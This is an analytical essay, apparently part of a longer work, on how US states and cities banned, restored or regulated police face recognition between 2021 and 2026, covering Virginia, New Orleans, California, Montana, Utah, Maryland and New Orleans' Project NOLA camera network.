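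Each department must also notify its local government before it starts using the technology, adopt a policy at least as strict as a State Police model, and publish a yearly report. Officers who search for reasons the law does not allow commit a misdemeanor. The law also set rules for the State Police, whom the ban had exempted, and Leftwich used this to win votes. "The state police are using this technology," he told the House. "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?"

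Supporters also pointed to the accuracy standard. Police may use only software that scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in a test by NIST, the federal laboratory, with little variation between demographic groups. Biometric Update, an industry news site, misread this as a maximum error rate of 2 percent. The true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. It does not limit how many innocent people the software also returns, which can be a hundred in a search of 10 million photographs. As Dave reported, the software has to reach 98 percent in only one NIST test, so a vendor can qualify on posed photographs.

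In a letter to legislators, *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), the ACLU of Virginia and five other groups made a related objection. They wrote that NIST tests the software vendors submit, which may not be what police run, that its databases are smaller than those police search, and that it had not compared demographic groups on surveillance images. The Security Industry Association replied that NIST's tests used up to 12 million images, as many as police were likely to have. That was true of state mugshot collections but not of Clearview, which searches billions of images.

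The letter opposed police face recognition in principle but argued hardest for a warrant rule, because without one nobody would have to write down why a search was needed. Surovell answered that the courts could not handle 12,000 requests and that police do not need a warrant to hold a lineup. His figure covers all of Fairfax's searches over an unstated period, so the yearly burden on judges is unclear. But it suggests that police were running the software routinely, and the more often a department searches, the more a warrant rule would burden it.

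None of the letter's signers came from the right. They included a defense lawyers' association, a student network and a group that campaigns on marijuana laws. Republican opponents of the bill had no organizations from the right to help them press wavering colleagues.

### New Orleans bans face recognition and restores it

New Orleans police had told the public for years that they did not use face recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local nonprofit news site, reported that detectives were sending photographs to the Louisiana State Police and the FBI to be searched. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), the ACLU of Louisiana then obtained emails that showed an established procedure for these requests. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent, said he had not known about it and that the department had no policy on it.

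The New Orleans council voted 6 to 1 on December 17, 2020, for an ordinance banning face recognition, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, software that predicts crime, and devices that imitate cell towers to intercept phone signals. Officials could not use these tools or ask anyone else to. They could use evidence from another agency only if the city had neither requested it nor known about it, a stricter rule than Boston's.

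The sponsor, Jason Williams, had worked on the text with a local group called Eye on Surveillance. Their first draft would have required council approval for new surveillance tools and regular reports on existing ones. The Lens later reported that Williams removed those requirements at the police department's request. That concession was a poor basis for a lasting settlement, because the police still lost the tool that detectives were using.

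Ferguson asked the council to wait while he wrote a policy, and council member Cyndi Nguyen proposed a delay but later voted for the ban. According to Government Technology's *New Orleans to Reform Police Use of Facial Recognition Tech*, Williams was due to leave in January to become district attorney, so a delay would have left the ordinance without its sponsor. The council passed the ban before he left, but he was no longer a member when the council had to defend it.

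Five of the seven council members elected in late 2021 were new. In February 2022 one of the new members, Eugene Green, introduced a bill written by Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration that would have permitted all four banned tools in some circumstances. It gave this power to "the City or any City official", so departments with no role in law enforcement could have used the tools. When a committee took up the bill in June, three members objected that it could be used to spy on city employees and residents. One of them, JP Morrell, called it "infinitely more permissible" than the careful policy the police had written for themselves, and even Ferguson agreed it was vague.

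Green returned on July 21 with a narrower ordinance. It kept the bans on predicting crime and tracking people by traits. It let police ask a state intelligence center to run an investigative search for listed violent crimes, but they still could not run one themselves. Under the department's policy, a detective first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect and get a supervisor's permission. Several analysts at the center then had to agree on a match. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that the council passed the ordinance 4 to 2, with Green, Freddie King, Oliver Thomas and Joe Giarrusso in favor and Morrell and Lesli Harris against. Helena Moreno, another critic, did not vote because she was at home with COVID-19 symptoms.

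Giarrusso and Moreno were the only council members left from 2020, and only Giarrusso voted for both the ban and its reversal. Most of the change in New Orleans came from new members, whereas many of Virginia's legislators changed their minds. Party doesn't explain the reversal, since the mayor and every council member were Democrats.

#### Judges decline a role

Harris, Moreno and Morrell won some limits two weeks later, on August 4, when the council voted 6 to 0 to require quarterly reports on each request and its outcome. It also barred police from using face recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June, and Louisiana had made performing an abortion a crime. This gave critics a new argument, that the harm from a search depends partly on which laws police enforce with it, and the state legislature, not the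 council, writes the criminal law.

The bill would also have required a judge's approval for each search. Moreno dropped that rule after criminal court judges objected that they did not know how the technology worked, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Their administrator wrote that nobody had given them a presentation on it. One resident asked the council why it had approved the technology if judges did not understand it. The judges' refusal showed that warrant rules work only if courts are willing and prepared to apply them.

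Civil libertarians had opposed the reversal throughout. In May, EPIC (2022) and a coalition led by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, urged the council to keep the ban. They argued that the banned tools had no demonstrated effect on crime, misidentified people of some races more often, and put personal data at risk of theft. After the July vote, the ACLU of Louisiana said the ordinance depended on police "promises to write their own rules and follow them". The group still supported the August ordinance as a first step and kept bargaining over rules for a technology it wanted banned.

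The 2022 ordinance did not authorize live face recognition, but by 2025 a private group's cameras had been sending police live alerts, as *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes.

### California's ban expires

California's ban, which barred police from using face recognition on body cameras or on footage from them, expired on January 1, 2023. Phil Ting, a Democratic assemblyman from San Francisco, sponsored it in 2019 and wanted it to be permanent, but he accepted a three-year sunset clause to get the bill through the Senate.

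The ACLU had helped Ting repeat its test on Congress, this time with the state's 120 legislators. Amazon's program compared them with 25,000 arrest photographs and wrongly matched 26, including Ting. Police associations opposed the bill, but few if any California departments were using face recognition on body cameras, so the ban had little effect on them at the time.

In May 2022, Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* reported that California could soon undo its restrictions. Steven Bradford, a Democratic state senator, had introduced a bill to make the ban permanent. The bill failed in the Senate, where Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats.

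Opponents of the bans in Virginia and New Orleans had to win a vote to end them, and the Virginia House rejected repeal once before approving it. California's ban had a sunset clause, so its supporters had to win a vote to keep it. Legislators there who did not want to choose between the police and the ACLU could abstain, which had the same effect as voting no.

The ban's supporters then divided. In 2023 Ting proposed rules that would let police use face recognition under conditions, and the ACLU opposed his bill. Lori Wilson, another Democrat, proposed a new ban on its use with body cameras. Neither bill became law, so California police had no statewide limit of this kind. A sunset clause can help win votes for a ban, but the same coalition has to win again a few years later, when the bill may have a different sponsor and the murder rate may be higher.

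### Was crime the reason?

Supporters of the reversals usually cited rising crime. New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, more per resident than any other American city, according to Myers. Virginia's debate centered on individual cases, including that of a suspected serial murderer the press called the "shopping cart killer" and an unsolved killing at a cash machine in Falls Church.

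Rising crime gave police chiefs and mayors a strong argument against the bans, but it did not determine whether they survived. Myers writes that New Orleans passed its ban when murders were at their lowest in decades, but the low came in 2019, when the city had about 120 murders. The council passed the ban near the end of 2020, a year with nearly 200. Boston and Portland, Maine, kept their bans through the same national rise in murders.

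#### Evidence from police

Before the July vote in New Orleans, Harris asked Sergeant David Barnes how often the department had used face recognition before the ban and with what results, and he did not know. Barnes did describe a rape investigation during the ban in which police had an image of the suspect but eventually identified him through DNA, after he had committed another rape, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). The case is a serious argument against a ban without exceptions, though whether a search would have found him depends on the quality of the image and whether his photograph was in the database.

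In Virginia, a retired police major, Christian Quinn, testified that his unit in Northern Virginia had used the technology in thousands of cases without a single misidentification. That is hard to believe without an audit, because a department learns of a false match only if someone later proves it wrong. He also said a search had helped to clear a man who was in jail at the time of the crime, which is plausible and easy to check. Surovell compared the technology with lineups, which he said were wrong 40 percent of the time. The comparison is flawed because police often put the person the software finds into a lineup, so a search can add its errors to the witness's.

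The new ordinance soon produced better evidence. Politico examined the New Orleans police department's requests from October 2022 to August 2023 and found that 15 searches had gone ahead. Nine returned no match, three returned a wrong match and three returned a correct one. Fourteen of the 15 searches were for Black suspects. Even if all three correct matches led to convictions, they could hardly have changed the level of violence in a city with 145 murders in six months. Fifteen searches are too few to measure the software's accuracy, but they do show that police had promised more than they could deliver.

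#### Evidence from comparisons between cities

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, is the main published study to find that face recognition reduces violence. They followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted the software in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in violence after a city adopted it with the change over the same years in cities that had not. Rates of serious violence and homicide fell further in the adopting cities. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

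This is better evidence than any testimony legislators heard in 2022, but it has several weaknesses. Cities choose when to adopt face recognition, and a department that buys it may well buy cameras and hire analysts around the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The standard method for comparing cities that adopt at different times also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. This can mislead when early adopters benefit more, and the study did find larger reductions among them.

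That finding is also hard to explain because the software had improved greatly by 2018, so the earliest adopters had by far the worst versions. If correct matches reduced violence, the later adopters should have done at least as well. Early departments may have had more years to learn how to use the tool, or they may have been better at fighting crime in other ways.

The data also end in 2020, so they cannot show what happens when a city gives up face recognition or restores it. Murders in New Orleans fell steeply in 2023 and 2024, after the council restored searches, but they also fell in most large cities. Boston, which still had its ban, recorded its fewest murders in decades in 2024. The research does not rule out that face recognition helps solve some violent crimes, but it does not support the claim that the 2020 and 2021 bans made violence worse.

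### Lobbying and public opinion

The companies were much better organized in Virginia in 2022 than in 2021. Weiss (2022) reported that Clearview hired six lobbyists to press for the change and that its software would meet the 98 percent standard. The Security Industry Association promoted the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Youngkin to sign it (*SB 741 Support Letter*, 2022). Surovell told Dave that company lobbyists had come prepared to balance individual liberties with investigators' needs.

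Lobbying probably influenced the terms of Virginia's law more than the decision to replace the ban. Fairfax wanted its system back for its own reasons, and its senator sponsored the bill. In New Orleans, the pressure came from the mayor, the police chief and local civic and business groups. The Security Industry Association publicized that reversal and cited it and Virginia's as proof of a national trend. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* made a similar prediction in May 2022 but still counted 17 full or partial local bans. Most of those survived the year.

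Opinion polls gave legislators little reason to defend a ban. The Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 American adults in November 2021 whether widespread police use of face recognition would be good or bad for society. Forty-six percent said good, 27 percent said bad and 27 percent were unsure. However, 57 percent expected widespread use to leave crime about the same.

The Security Industry Association cites a Zogby poll of Virginians from October 2021, three months into the ban. Seventy-five percent said police use was appropriate and beneficial, 77 percent supported it for solving crimes and 87 percent for finding missing people. The association says the results were consistent across party lines but gives no separate figures for Democrats and Republicans. It also had an interest in the result. The gap between Zogby's 75 percent and Pew's 46 percent suggests that wording strongly affects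 the answers. People are more likely to approve when asked about finding missing people than when asked about society as a whole, which lets them think about being watched.

Neither poll measured how much people cared. A general preference for police use would not force legislators to repeal a ban, but it made voters unlikely to punish those who did. If opinion really was similar in both parties, neither had much to gain by championing the ban.

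### Police who had never agreed

Maine kept its limits through the same years, although its legislature had moved almost as fast as Virginia's, from a bill in April 2021 to final votes in June. During those weeks it negotiated with the State Police, who accepted a ban on most uses in return for a lawful way to request searches. Virginia's bill passed without a comparable bargain. The departments that lost their systems had strong reason to return to the legislature the next year, and the department that the ban exempted had no reason to defend it.

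Bans mattered more to police who had already used the software. Fairfax had run thousands of searches, and New Orleans detectives had a routine for requesting them. Boston's police said they did not use face recognition when the council banned it, and they did not campaign to overturn the ban. Minneapolis is an exception, since its police had used Clearview and its ban survived, but that department had lost much of its standing after George Floyd's murder. The New Orleans police had also lost credibility in 2020, when reporters revealed that they had falsely denied using face recognition for years, but by 2022 the council was more worried about murder than about those denials.

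Vermont had kept most of its ban by adding an exception for child sexual exploitation cases. Virginia's General Assembly could have taken the same approach under its own ban by authorizing face recognition for a short list of grave crimes. Surovell's bill instead covered 14 purposes and any crime for which police had reasonable suspicion.

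## 2023 to 2024: Warrant rules in Montana and Utah, and Maryland's statewide law

In 2023, Montana became the first state to require a warrant for police face recognition, and Utah followed in 2024. Virginia's 2022 law had let police run searches without a judge's approval, and judges in New Orleans had objected to approving searches at all. Republicans controlled the legislatures in Montana and Utah. Maryland, where Democrats hold large majorities, passed a detailed law in 2024 that did not require its own police to get a warrant.

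### Montana's SB 397

Representative Katie Sullivan, a Democrat from Missoula, introduced Montana's first face recognition bill, which failed in 2021. The legislature then ordered a study. *Behind the Mask*, by the legislative analyst Erin Sullivan (2022), reported that the state's criminal intelligence center had no face recognition software and had received only 13 requests involving the technology in five years. Eleven came from federal agencies, mostly the US Marshals Service looking for fugitives, one from Indiana's state police and one from Montana investigators.

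The study committee considered two draft bills, one to prohibit face recognition and one to restrict it. The restrictive draft already required a warrant or court order, according to the Missoula Current. After 14 months, the members agreed that the state should act but disagreed on how, News From The States reported in *Debate on how to regulate facial recognition technology trudges on*. They recommended neither draft.

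Kenneth Bogner, a Republican senator from Miles City, introduced SB 397 in February 2023. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 397* lists eight other Republicans and two Democrats, including Sullivan, as sponsors.

#### The rules and their exceptions

The law bans "continuous facial surveillance", which means matching faces in public places or in outside image collections against a prepared list. The ban covers both live face recognition and running the software over stored video to see who was there. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), agencies may not put cameras for this purpose on public buildings or roads. Outside the law's exceptions, state and local agencies may not obtain, keep, request or use face recognition, or hire a company to do it for them.

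Police may request a search for an unidentified person in an image if they have probable cause to believe that the person committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. They need a warrant first, unless an emergency poses an imminent threat to someone. They also don't need a warrant to search for missing or endangered people or to identify someone who has died.

Laperruque praises the rest of the law but objects to its inclusion of witnesses. If one person at a large protest committed an assault, police could ask for a warrant to identify dozens of other marchers because they might have seen it.

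Montana also adopted several of the milder restrictions. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, police may not search with a sketch, and a person must review the results. Prosecutors must tell defendants about a search. The state's motor vehicle division cannot set up face recognition without the legislature's approval, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. State agencies may still use face recognition to verify identities, for example when people apply for unemployment benefits, if the agency gives notice (MTPR's *Two bills to regulate facial recognition technology advance* (2023)). Violations can lead to fines, damages and discipline for individual employees.

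#### The votes by party

Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023) breaks down each vote by party. Republicans held 68 of the 100 House seats and 34 of the 50 Senate seats.

| Date in 2023 | Vote | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Senate committee | 10–0 | 7–0 | 3–0 |
| March 2 | Senate, third reading | 44–6 | 28–6 | 16–0 |
| April 13 | House Judiciary Committee | 14–5 | 8–5 | 6–0 |
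| April 17 | House, second reading | 62–36 | 31–35 | 31–1 |
| April 18 | House, third reading | 83–16 | 53–15 | 30–1 |
| April 24 | Senate accepts the House version | 49–0 | 34–0 | 15–0 |

The Montana House's second-reading vote on April 17 is probably the best measure of what members thought, because that is when legislators debate a bill. More Republicans opposed the bill than supported it, but it advanced because nearly every Democrat voted yes. The next day, 22 more Republicans supported it, perhaps because it was going to pass anyway. Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed it on June 29.

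Republican votes alone were enough to pass the bill in the Senate but not in the House. Montana's warrant rule therefore needed a cross-party coalition, even though Republicans outnumbered Democrats two to one in the legislature.

### Why conservatives wanted a warrant rule

Only two people spoke for the bill at its first hearing, Smith reports in *GOP bill would limit how MT law can use facial recognition technology*. They were Katie Sullivan, who wanted to show that it had support in both parties, and Kendall Cotton of the Frontier Institute, a Montana group that works to limit the power of government. Three opponents, mostly from police and security associations, said the bill would interfere with investigations and should cover more crimes. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, the trade group that had promoted Virginia's reversal, called it "an incomplete product".

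Supporters argued mainly from the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires police to get a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, before searching a home or private papers. Courts have not settled whether comparing someone's face with a database counts as a search, so police can usually do it without asking a judge. Bogner's bill settled the question for Montana by statute. He had already put a state constitutional amendment requiring a warrant for electronic data and communications on the 2022 ballot. *Protecting Montanans from Government Surveillance* (Bogner, 2023) reports that the amendment won more support than any candidate or other measure that year.

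A warrant rule suits legislators who distrust surveillance but support the police. Bogner could tell voters that detectives could still use face recognition to solve murders and kidnappings if a judge approved.

The rule also placed little burden on Montana's police. The state's intelligence center received two face recognition requests in the year to June 2023, according to the Montana Analysis and Technical Information Center's *Legislative Report Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* (2023). Nobody in Montana could argue, as Senator Surovell had in Virginia about Fairfax County's 12,000 searches, that courts could not handle the volume. Montana's vote is therefore stronger evidence that Republicans will support a warrant rule in principle than that they will impose one on police who search every day.

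#### The argument about federal databases

Bogner also wrote that the biggest technological threats to Montanans' rights came from the federal government and its "deep state". The Tenth Amendment Center bases a strategy for states on this distrust.

Its argument starts from the FBI's national face recognition system, which opened in 2014 and relies partly on photographs from the states. Federal grants also pay for local police cameras and other surveillance equipment. The information then reaches federal agencies through fusion centers, offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Congress has done nothing to limit the system, but federal agencies would find it much harder to gather information without state and local help. Congress cannot force state agencies to help. A state can therefore weaken federal surveillance by restricting its own agencies, because "data that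 doesn't exist cannot be entered into federal databases".

This argument lets conservatives vote to restrict police technology without criticizing the local sheriff. Montana's records give it some support, since 11 of the 13 requests in the study came from federal agencies. But the state's intelligence center released photographs to those agencies, and it holds those photographs whether or not Montana's police may use face recognition. SB 397 restricts searches that Montana officials run or request, so it probably does little to stop a federal agency that already has a driver's license photo from searching with it on its own system.

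#### The ACLU of Montana stays out

The ACLU of Montana did not join the alliance behind SB 397. It had asked for a full ban and objected to the exceptions for police and schools. Its review of the session lists the bill as "monitored", neither supported nor opposed (ACLU of Montana, 2023). The Sun River Valley school district had already installed face recognition, and Katie Sullivan had introduced a separate bill to restrict it in schools.

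The group did work with Republicans on related bills. It supported a law on genetic and other biometric data sponsored by Daniel Zolnikov, who was also a sponsor of SB 397. Gianforte vetoed a Republican bill it supported on warrants for taking children from their families when there was no emergency. During the same session, the group fought the Republican majority over abortion, transgender health care and penalties that could apply to protesters. In May it sued over the House's censure of Zooey Zephyr, a transgender Democrat.

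The ACLU of Montana stayed neutral on the bill, which let it keep its position that police should not have the technology. Its neutrality did not lose the bill any Democratic votes. Small-government conservatives and Democratic legislators, who agreed on little else, both supported the bill without the group's backing.

### Utah's warrant rule

Utah's 2021 law required search requests to go through the Department of Public Safety and limited them to listed purposes. In 2024 the legislature added a warrant rule for obtaining "biometric surveillance information", which Laperruque reads as covering every police search that identifies someone by face. The rule could not have passed without Republican votes.

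Utah's rule probably affects police more than Montana's, because the Department of Public Safety was already running searches for other agencies. But Utah's exceptions are wider. Like Montana, Utah exempts emergencies and the identification of missing or dead people. It also exempts face recognition at police buildings, courthouses, public schools, airports and critical infrastructure. Police also need no warrant when they have a documented, reasonable suspicion that a specific person threatens to commit a violent felony.

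Laperruque warns that the last exception seems to let police scan crowds in some cases. Officers looking for one dangerous man could scan everyone at a stadium, and no judge would review whether their suspicion was reasonable. He calls reasonable suspicion too low a standard for crowd scanning, where errors are common and nearly everyone scanned is innocent.

Utah's statute also does not specify whether a warrant can be used to identify witnesses and bystanders. Utah does not appear in Laperruque's lists of states with a sole-basis rule or a duty to notify defendants, so a defendant may never learn of a search that a judge approved.

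### Maryland's long negotiation

Maryland police had used face recognition for more than a decade. A state system compares photos of unknown people with driver's license, prison and arrest photos, and each police agency set its own rules for using it, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024). A warrant rule or a ban would have disrupted routine police work, as it would have in Fairfax County.

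Charles Sydnor, a Democrat from Baltimore County, tried and failed to pass a moratorium in 2017. A later bill to create a task force also failed, so he and David Moon, a Democratic delegate, invited its intended members to meet anyway. The Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony Regarding SB 182* (2024) describes the group of 14, which included police, prosecutors, the public defender's office, a trade group, a software vendor, an academic and civil rights advocates. They met more than ten times over five months. For most of that time, they assumed that the state system was the only one in use in Maryland, which suggests that even the people writing the rules knew little about police practice.

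Maryland's first bills, in 2022, did not pass. In 2023 the State Police and Scott Shellenberger, the chief prosecutor of Baltimore County, opposed a new version, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2023). The Security Industry Association and the state corrections department also opposed it, while the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, supported it. The House passed its version by 121 to 9 on the last day of the session. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final text, but the legislature ran out of time to pass it, according to *SB 182 Criminal Procedure* (Popkin, Mansfield and Mehu, 2023), a letter from the state's police chiefs and sheriffs.

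Sydnor and Moon reintroduced the agreed text in 2024 as SB 182 and HB 338. Shellenberger and the Security Industry Association now supported it, as did the police chiefs, the sheriffs, the public defender's office and Alonzo Sawyer, a Maryland man who had spent more than a week in jail in 2022 after a false match. Four of the eight original sponsors of the House bill were Republicans.

#### What each side gave up

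The police's largest concession was to limit their use of face recognition to a list of crimes. The list includes violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, hate crimes, stalking, some weapons offenses, serious cruelty to animals and importing fentanyl. It leaves out ordinary theft, so the law would probably have barred a search like the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams. The Security Industry Association's *Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls the list "a very significant compromise" by the police and says it will needlessly limit leads in other cases. The trade group still endorsed the law because the list made a deal possible.

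In return, police kept the ability to run searches without a judge's approval and to use outside databases. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), the text of SB 182 as signed, allows searches of license photographs, mugshots, and any other database whose owner has an agreement with the police about how it collects images. With such an agreement, police could use commercial services such as Clearview AI. Sydnor's testimony described a plan for the state to approve a single vendor for all police, but the signed law contains no such rule.

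| Issue | Montana (2023) | Utah (2021 and 2024) | Maryland (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval | Warrant, with narrow exceptions | Warrant, with wide exceptions | Not required |
| Crimes covered | Serious crimes defined by statute | Listed purposes, including felonies | Listed crimes, plus a general category for public threats |
| Live face recognition | Banned | Apparently allowed in some cases | Banned in criminal investigations |
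| Notice to defendants | Required | Not required | Required, with the systems and databases used |
| Sole-basis rule | Yes | No | Yes, and the other evidence must be independent |

Several of Maryland's exceptions are broad. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law group, opposed the bill and preferred a ban. It objected that police may also search in cases that pose "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety", which could describe any crime whose suspect is still free. The law generally protects people exercising constitutional rights, but police may search for a protester whom they reasonably suspect of any crime, even a minor one. The group warned that this could include loitering or ignoring an officer's order. The law also does not restrict "otherwise legitimate activity unrelated to a criminal investigation".

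Since 2021, Maryland has required state and local officials to refuse requests for face recognition searches from federal immigration agents who don't have a warrant. The agencies covered reported no such requests in 2023. Maryland's Democrats thus distrusted federal access to state photographs, much as the Tenth Amendment Center does, but they let Maryland police search the same photographs without a judge's approval.

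#### The clause against stricter local rules

The House Judiciary Committee amended HB 338 and SB 182 to declare that "the state preempts the right of any local jurisdiction to regulate" police use of face recognition, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to Senate Bill 182*. The House passed HB 338 with this clause by 137 to 0 in March and SB 182 by 135 to 0 on April 4.

The Senate refused to accept the clause the next day. Each chamber then appointed two Democrats and one Republican to settle the disagreement. The Maryland General Assembly's *Conference Committee Report* (2024) recommended rejecting the House amendments, and on April 8 the Senate agreed by 46 to 0 and the House by 136 to 0. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed both bills on May 16.

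The Tenth Amendment Center (2024) reported that the conference committee had withdrawn the clause. Plain-text copies of the final legislative text of HB 338 still seem to contain it, as section 2-502, because they lose the line that Maryland prints through deleted words. The section numbers confirm the deletion, since adding the clause had moved the last section from 2-510 to 2-511, and the final text moves it back.

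In the signed text of SB 182, section 2-502 covers the use of face recognition results in court, and Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 2-502* (2026) shows the same rule in the current state code. The clause overriding local laws never became law. Another section requires police to audit their compliance with "applicable local laws", which would make little sense if the state had overridden those laws.

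Maryland's law therefore works as a minimum standard, although it doesn't expressly protect stricter local rules. Sydnor told The Baltimore Banner that he saw it as "more of a floor than a ceiling". Conduit Street's *New Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, from the state's association of counties, cites Montgomery County's police as an example of a department with stricter limits.

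No delegate voted against the House versions, even though they included a clause barring cities from setting stricter limits on police. Support for limits therefore did not translate into support for local control. The clause would have served the Security Industry Association's aim of uniform statewide rules, but the Senate kept it out of the law. Congress later faced a similar question on a larger scale when it considered overriding state AI laws.

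### Baltimore's ban and the police it did not cover

Baltimore shows why the clause mattered. In 2021 its city council voted 13 to 2 for a face recognition ban sponsored by Kristerfer Burnett, a Democrat. The ban applied to city agencies and went further than most by also covering businesses and residents, with criminal penalties. But it exempted the Baltimore Police Department, which had been under state control since the 1860s and was largely beyond the council's power. The police continued to use face recognition to search the state's photographs.

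Baltimore's ban had a sunset clause and expired at the end of 2022 when the council did not renew it. It ended much as California's did, without a vote to repeal it.

The state had long kept the council from governing the police department, but voters approved the department's return to city control in 2022 and again in 2024. In May 2024, a month after the legislature dropped the preemption clause, Burnett introduced bills to require the council's approval and public input before the police or other agencies could buy face recognition or other surveillance technology. The clause would have prevented the city from using that process to limit face recognition by police, just as it was gaining control of the department.

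### What civil libertarians gained and lost

Maryland's law divided critics of face recognition. The public defender's office called it "an initial step in the correct direction". Its lawyers represent people whom police have already identified with face recognition, so they could immediately use the law's requirement that prosecutors disclose the search, the databases and the results that police followed up. The Legal Defense Fund argued that even accurate software would worsen the unequal policing of Black neighborhoods, a problem that disclosure does not fix.

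The ACLU of Maryland also still wanted a ban. After the law passed, it tried to influence the State Police policy that every department using the technology must follow. In *MSP Developing Model Statewide Facial Recognition Policy* (August 2024), it asked for three further limits: police should not arrest anyone based on a match followed by a photo lineup, run face recognition on live or recorded video to watch people, or use private databases such as Clearview's, which contain images collected without consent.

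The lineup request concerns the law's most important weakness. The law bars police from telling a witness beforehand that software picked the suspect, and it requires evidence independent of the match. But it leaves unclear whether a witness who picks the same face provides that evidence, a question that Detroit's settlement with Williams resolves.

Regulation gave civil libertarians in Maryland several protections that a failed ban would not have. Police may no longer use live face recognition in criminal investigations or run a face recognition search for a shoplifter, and each department must audit its searches and publish yearly figures. Courts must generally exclude evidence from illegal searches and anything police found because of that evidence, a protection that Maine's negotiators gave up. But Maryland's law has no warrant rule, and people can sue only to make a police agency comply,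 not for damages.

The compromise also gave police groups a reason to defend the law, whereas local departments in Virginia had never accepted that state's ban. But legislators may want to widen the exceptions. In February 2026 Delegate Frank Conaway, a Baltimore Democrat who had become a sponsor of HB 338, introduced a bill to let police use face recognition on images from some home security cameras, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Law Enforcement* (2026).

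### How many states have limits

Laperruque's count of fifteen states at the end of 2024 includes New Jersey, where the limit came from a court ruling, so legislatures had acted in fourteen. The Security Industry Association counted Maryland as the thirteenth state to legislate and the only one to do so in 2024, but Utah also adopted its warrant rule that year.

Indiana's law on lineups, which took effect in 2026, raises Laperruque's total to at least sixteen, unless a state has since dropped its limits. A broader count could add Texas. Its AI law, in effect since January 2026, restricts the government's use of AI to identify people from biometric data or images gathered from public sources without their consent, but only where this would violate rights they already have.

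These totals combine very different laws. Oregon and New Hampshire restrict face recognition only when it is used with body cameras, and Alabama, where Republicans also control the legislature, has a sole-basis rule but no warrant rule. At the end of 2024, Montana and Utah were the only states that required police to get a warrant.

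## 2023 to 2026: Police face recognition that continued under restrictive laws

Police did not always obey the limits on face recognition that survived the reversals of 2022. Officers in New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin, Texas, obtained results that local rules forbade, in each case from someone outside the department who ran the software. New Orleans went furthest, because a private nonprofit there scanned everyone who walked past its cameras.

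### How Project NOLA worked

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Bars, hotels, churches and homeowners host its cameras and pay a fee, and staff watch the video from an office at the University of New Orleans. According to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), the network has more than 5,000 cameras. Lagarde added live face recognition in 2022, and by 2025 about 200 cameras could run it, mostly in and around the French Quarter.

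Lagarde loads photographs of wanted people into the system, relying on police press releases and social media posts. When a camera picks up a similar face, an app sends the possible match and its location to officers' phones. Staff can also reconstruct a person's movements by searching the past 30 days of video for their face. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reports that Project NOLA had no contract with the city and that individual officers downloaded the app and signed up for alerts.

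The council had not planned for this arrangement. Its 2022 ordinance allowed only investigative searches through a state center and kept a ban on face recognition as a surveillance tool. Lartey (2025) points out in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* that the council wrote those rules assuming police would do the searching.

### What the Washington Post found

On May 19, 2025, Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer reported in the *Washington Post* that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts since 2023. Ars Technica's *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet* (2025) summarizes their findings. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, and Project NOLA claimed at least 34. The police included none of these arrests in the reports the council required. At least four of those arrested were charged with nonviolent crimes, although the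 ordinance limited face recognition to violent ones. Officers seldom mentioned the alerts in their case reports, and the department kept no records of those it received, according to the ACLU (2025).

In a 2023 audit, police had complained that the lawful process took too long and often produced no match. The council had deliberately made the process slow so that several people would check each match, but officers had a faster alternative on their phones.

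Nobody outside Project NOLA can tell how accurate the alerts were. Schirm (2025), a reporter for the local television station WDSU, walked through the French Quarter with Lagarde after he had loaded his own photograph into the system. The cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. The test is good evidence that the system can find a man on its list, but it did not measure how often the system mistakes a stranger for one. Lagarde told NPR that the system registers hundreds of hits on busy days. Those could come from a few wanted people, since one man set off 74, or from many mistakes.

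The best evidence for the system came from a jail escape on May 16, 2025. Axios reports that the Louisiana State Police sent Project NOLA the escapees' details at 10:35 a.m. and that the cameras found two of them in the French Quarter within ten minutes, which led to one arrest. Live face recognition is most useful in cases like this, where police have a short list of dangerous people and recent photographs of each. The New Orleans police had already paused their own alerts, but this did not prevent the arrest.

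### How the police and Project NOLA explained it

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, said she concluded in April 2025, before the article appeared, that the alerts might violate the ordinance, and paused them. The *Post* was already asking questions by then. A department spokesman said the police did not own, manage or condone officers' use of Project NOLA's software. But Stanley of the ACLU said the department had let the nonprofit install cameras on city property.

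Kirkpatrick favors live face recognition and wants the city to run it. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told NPR.

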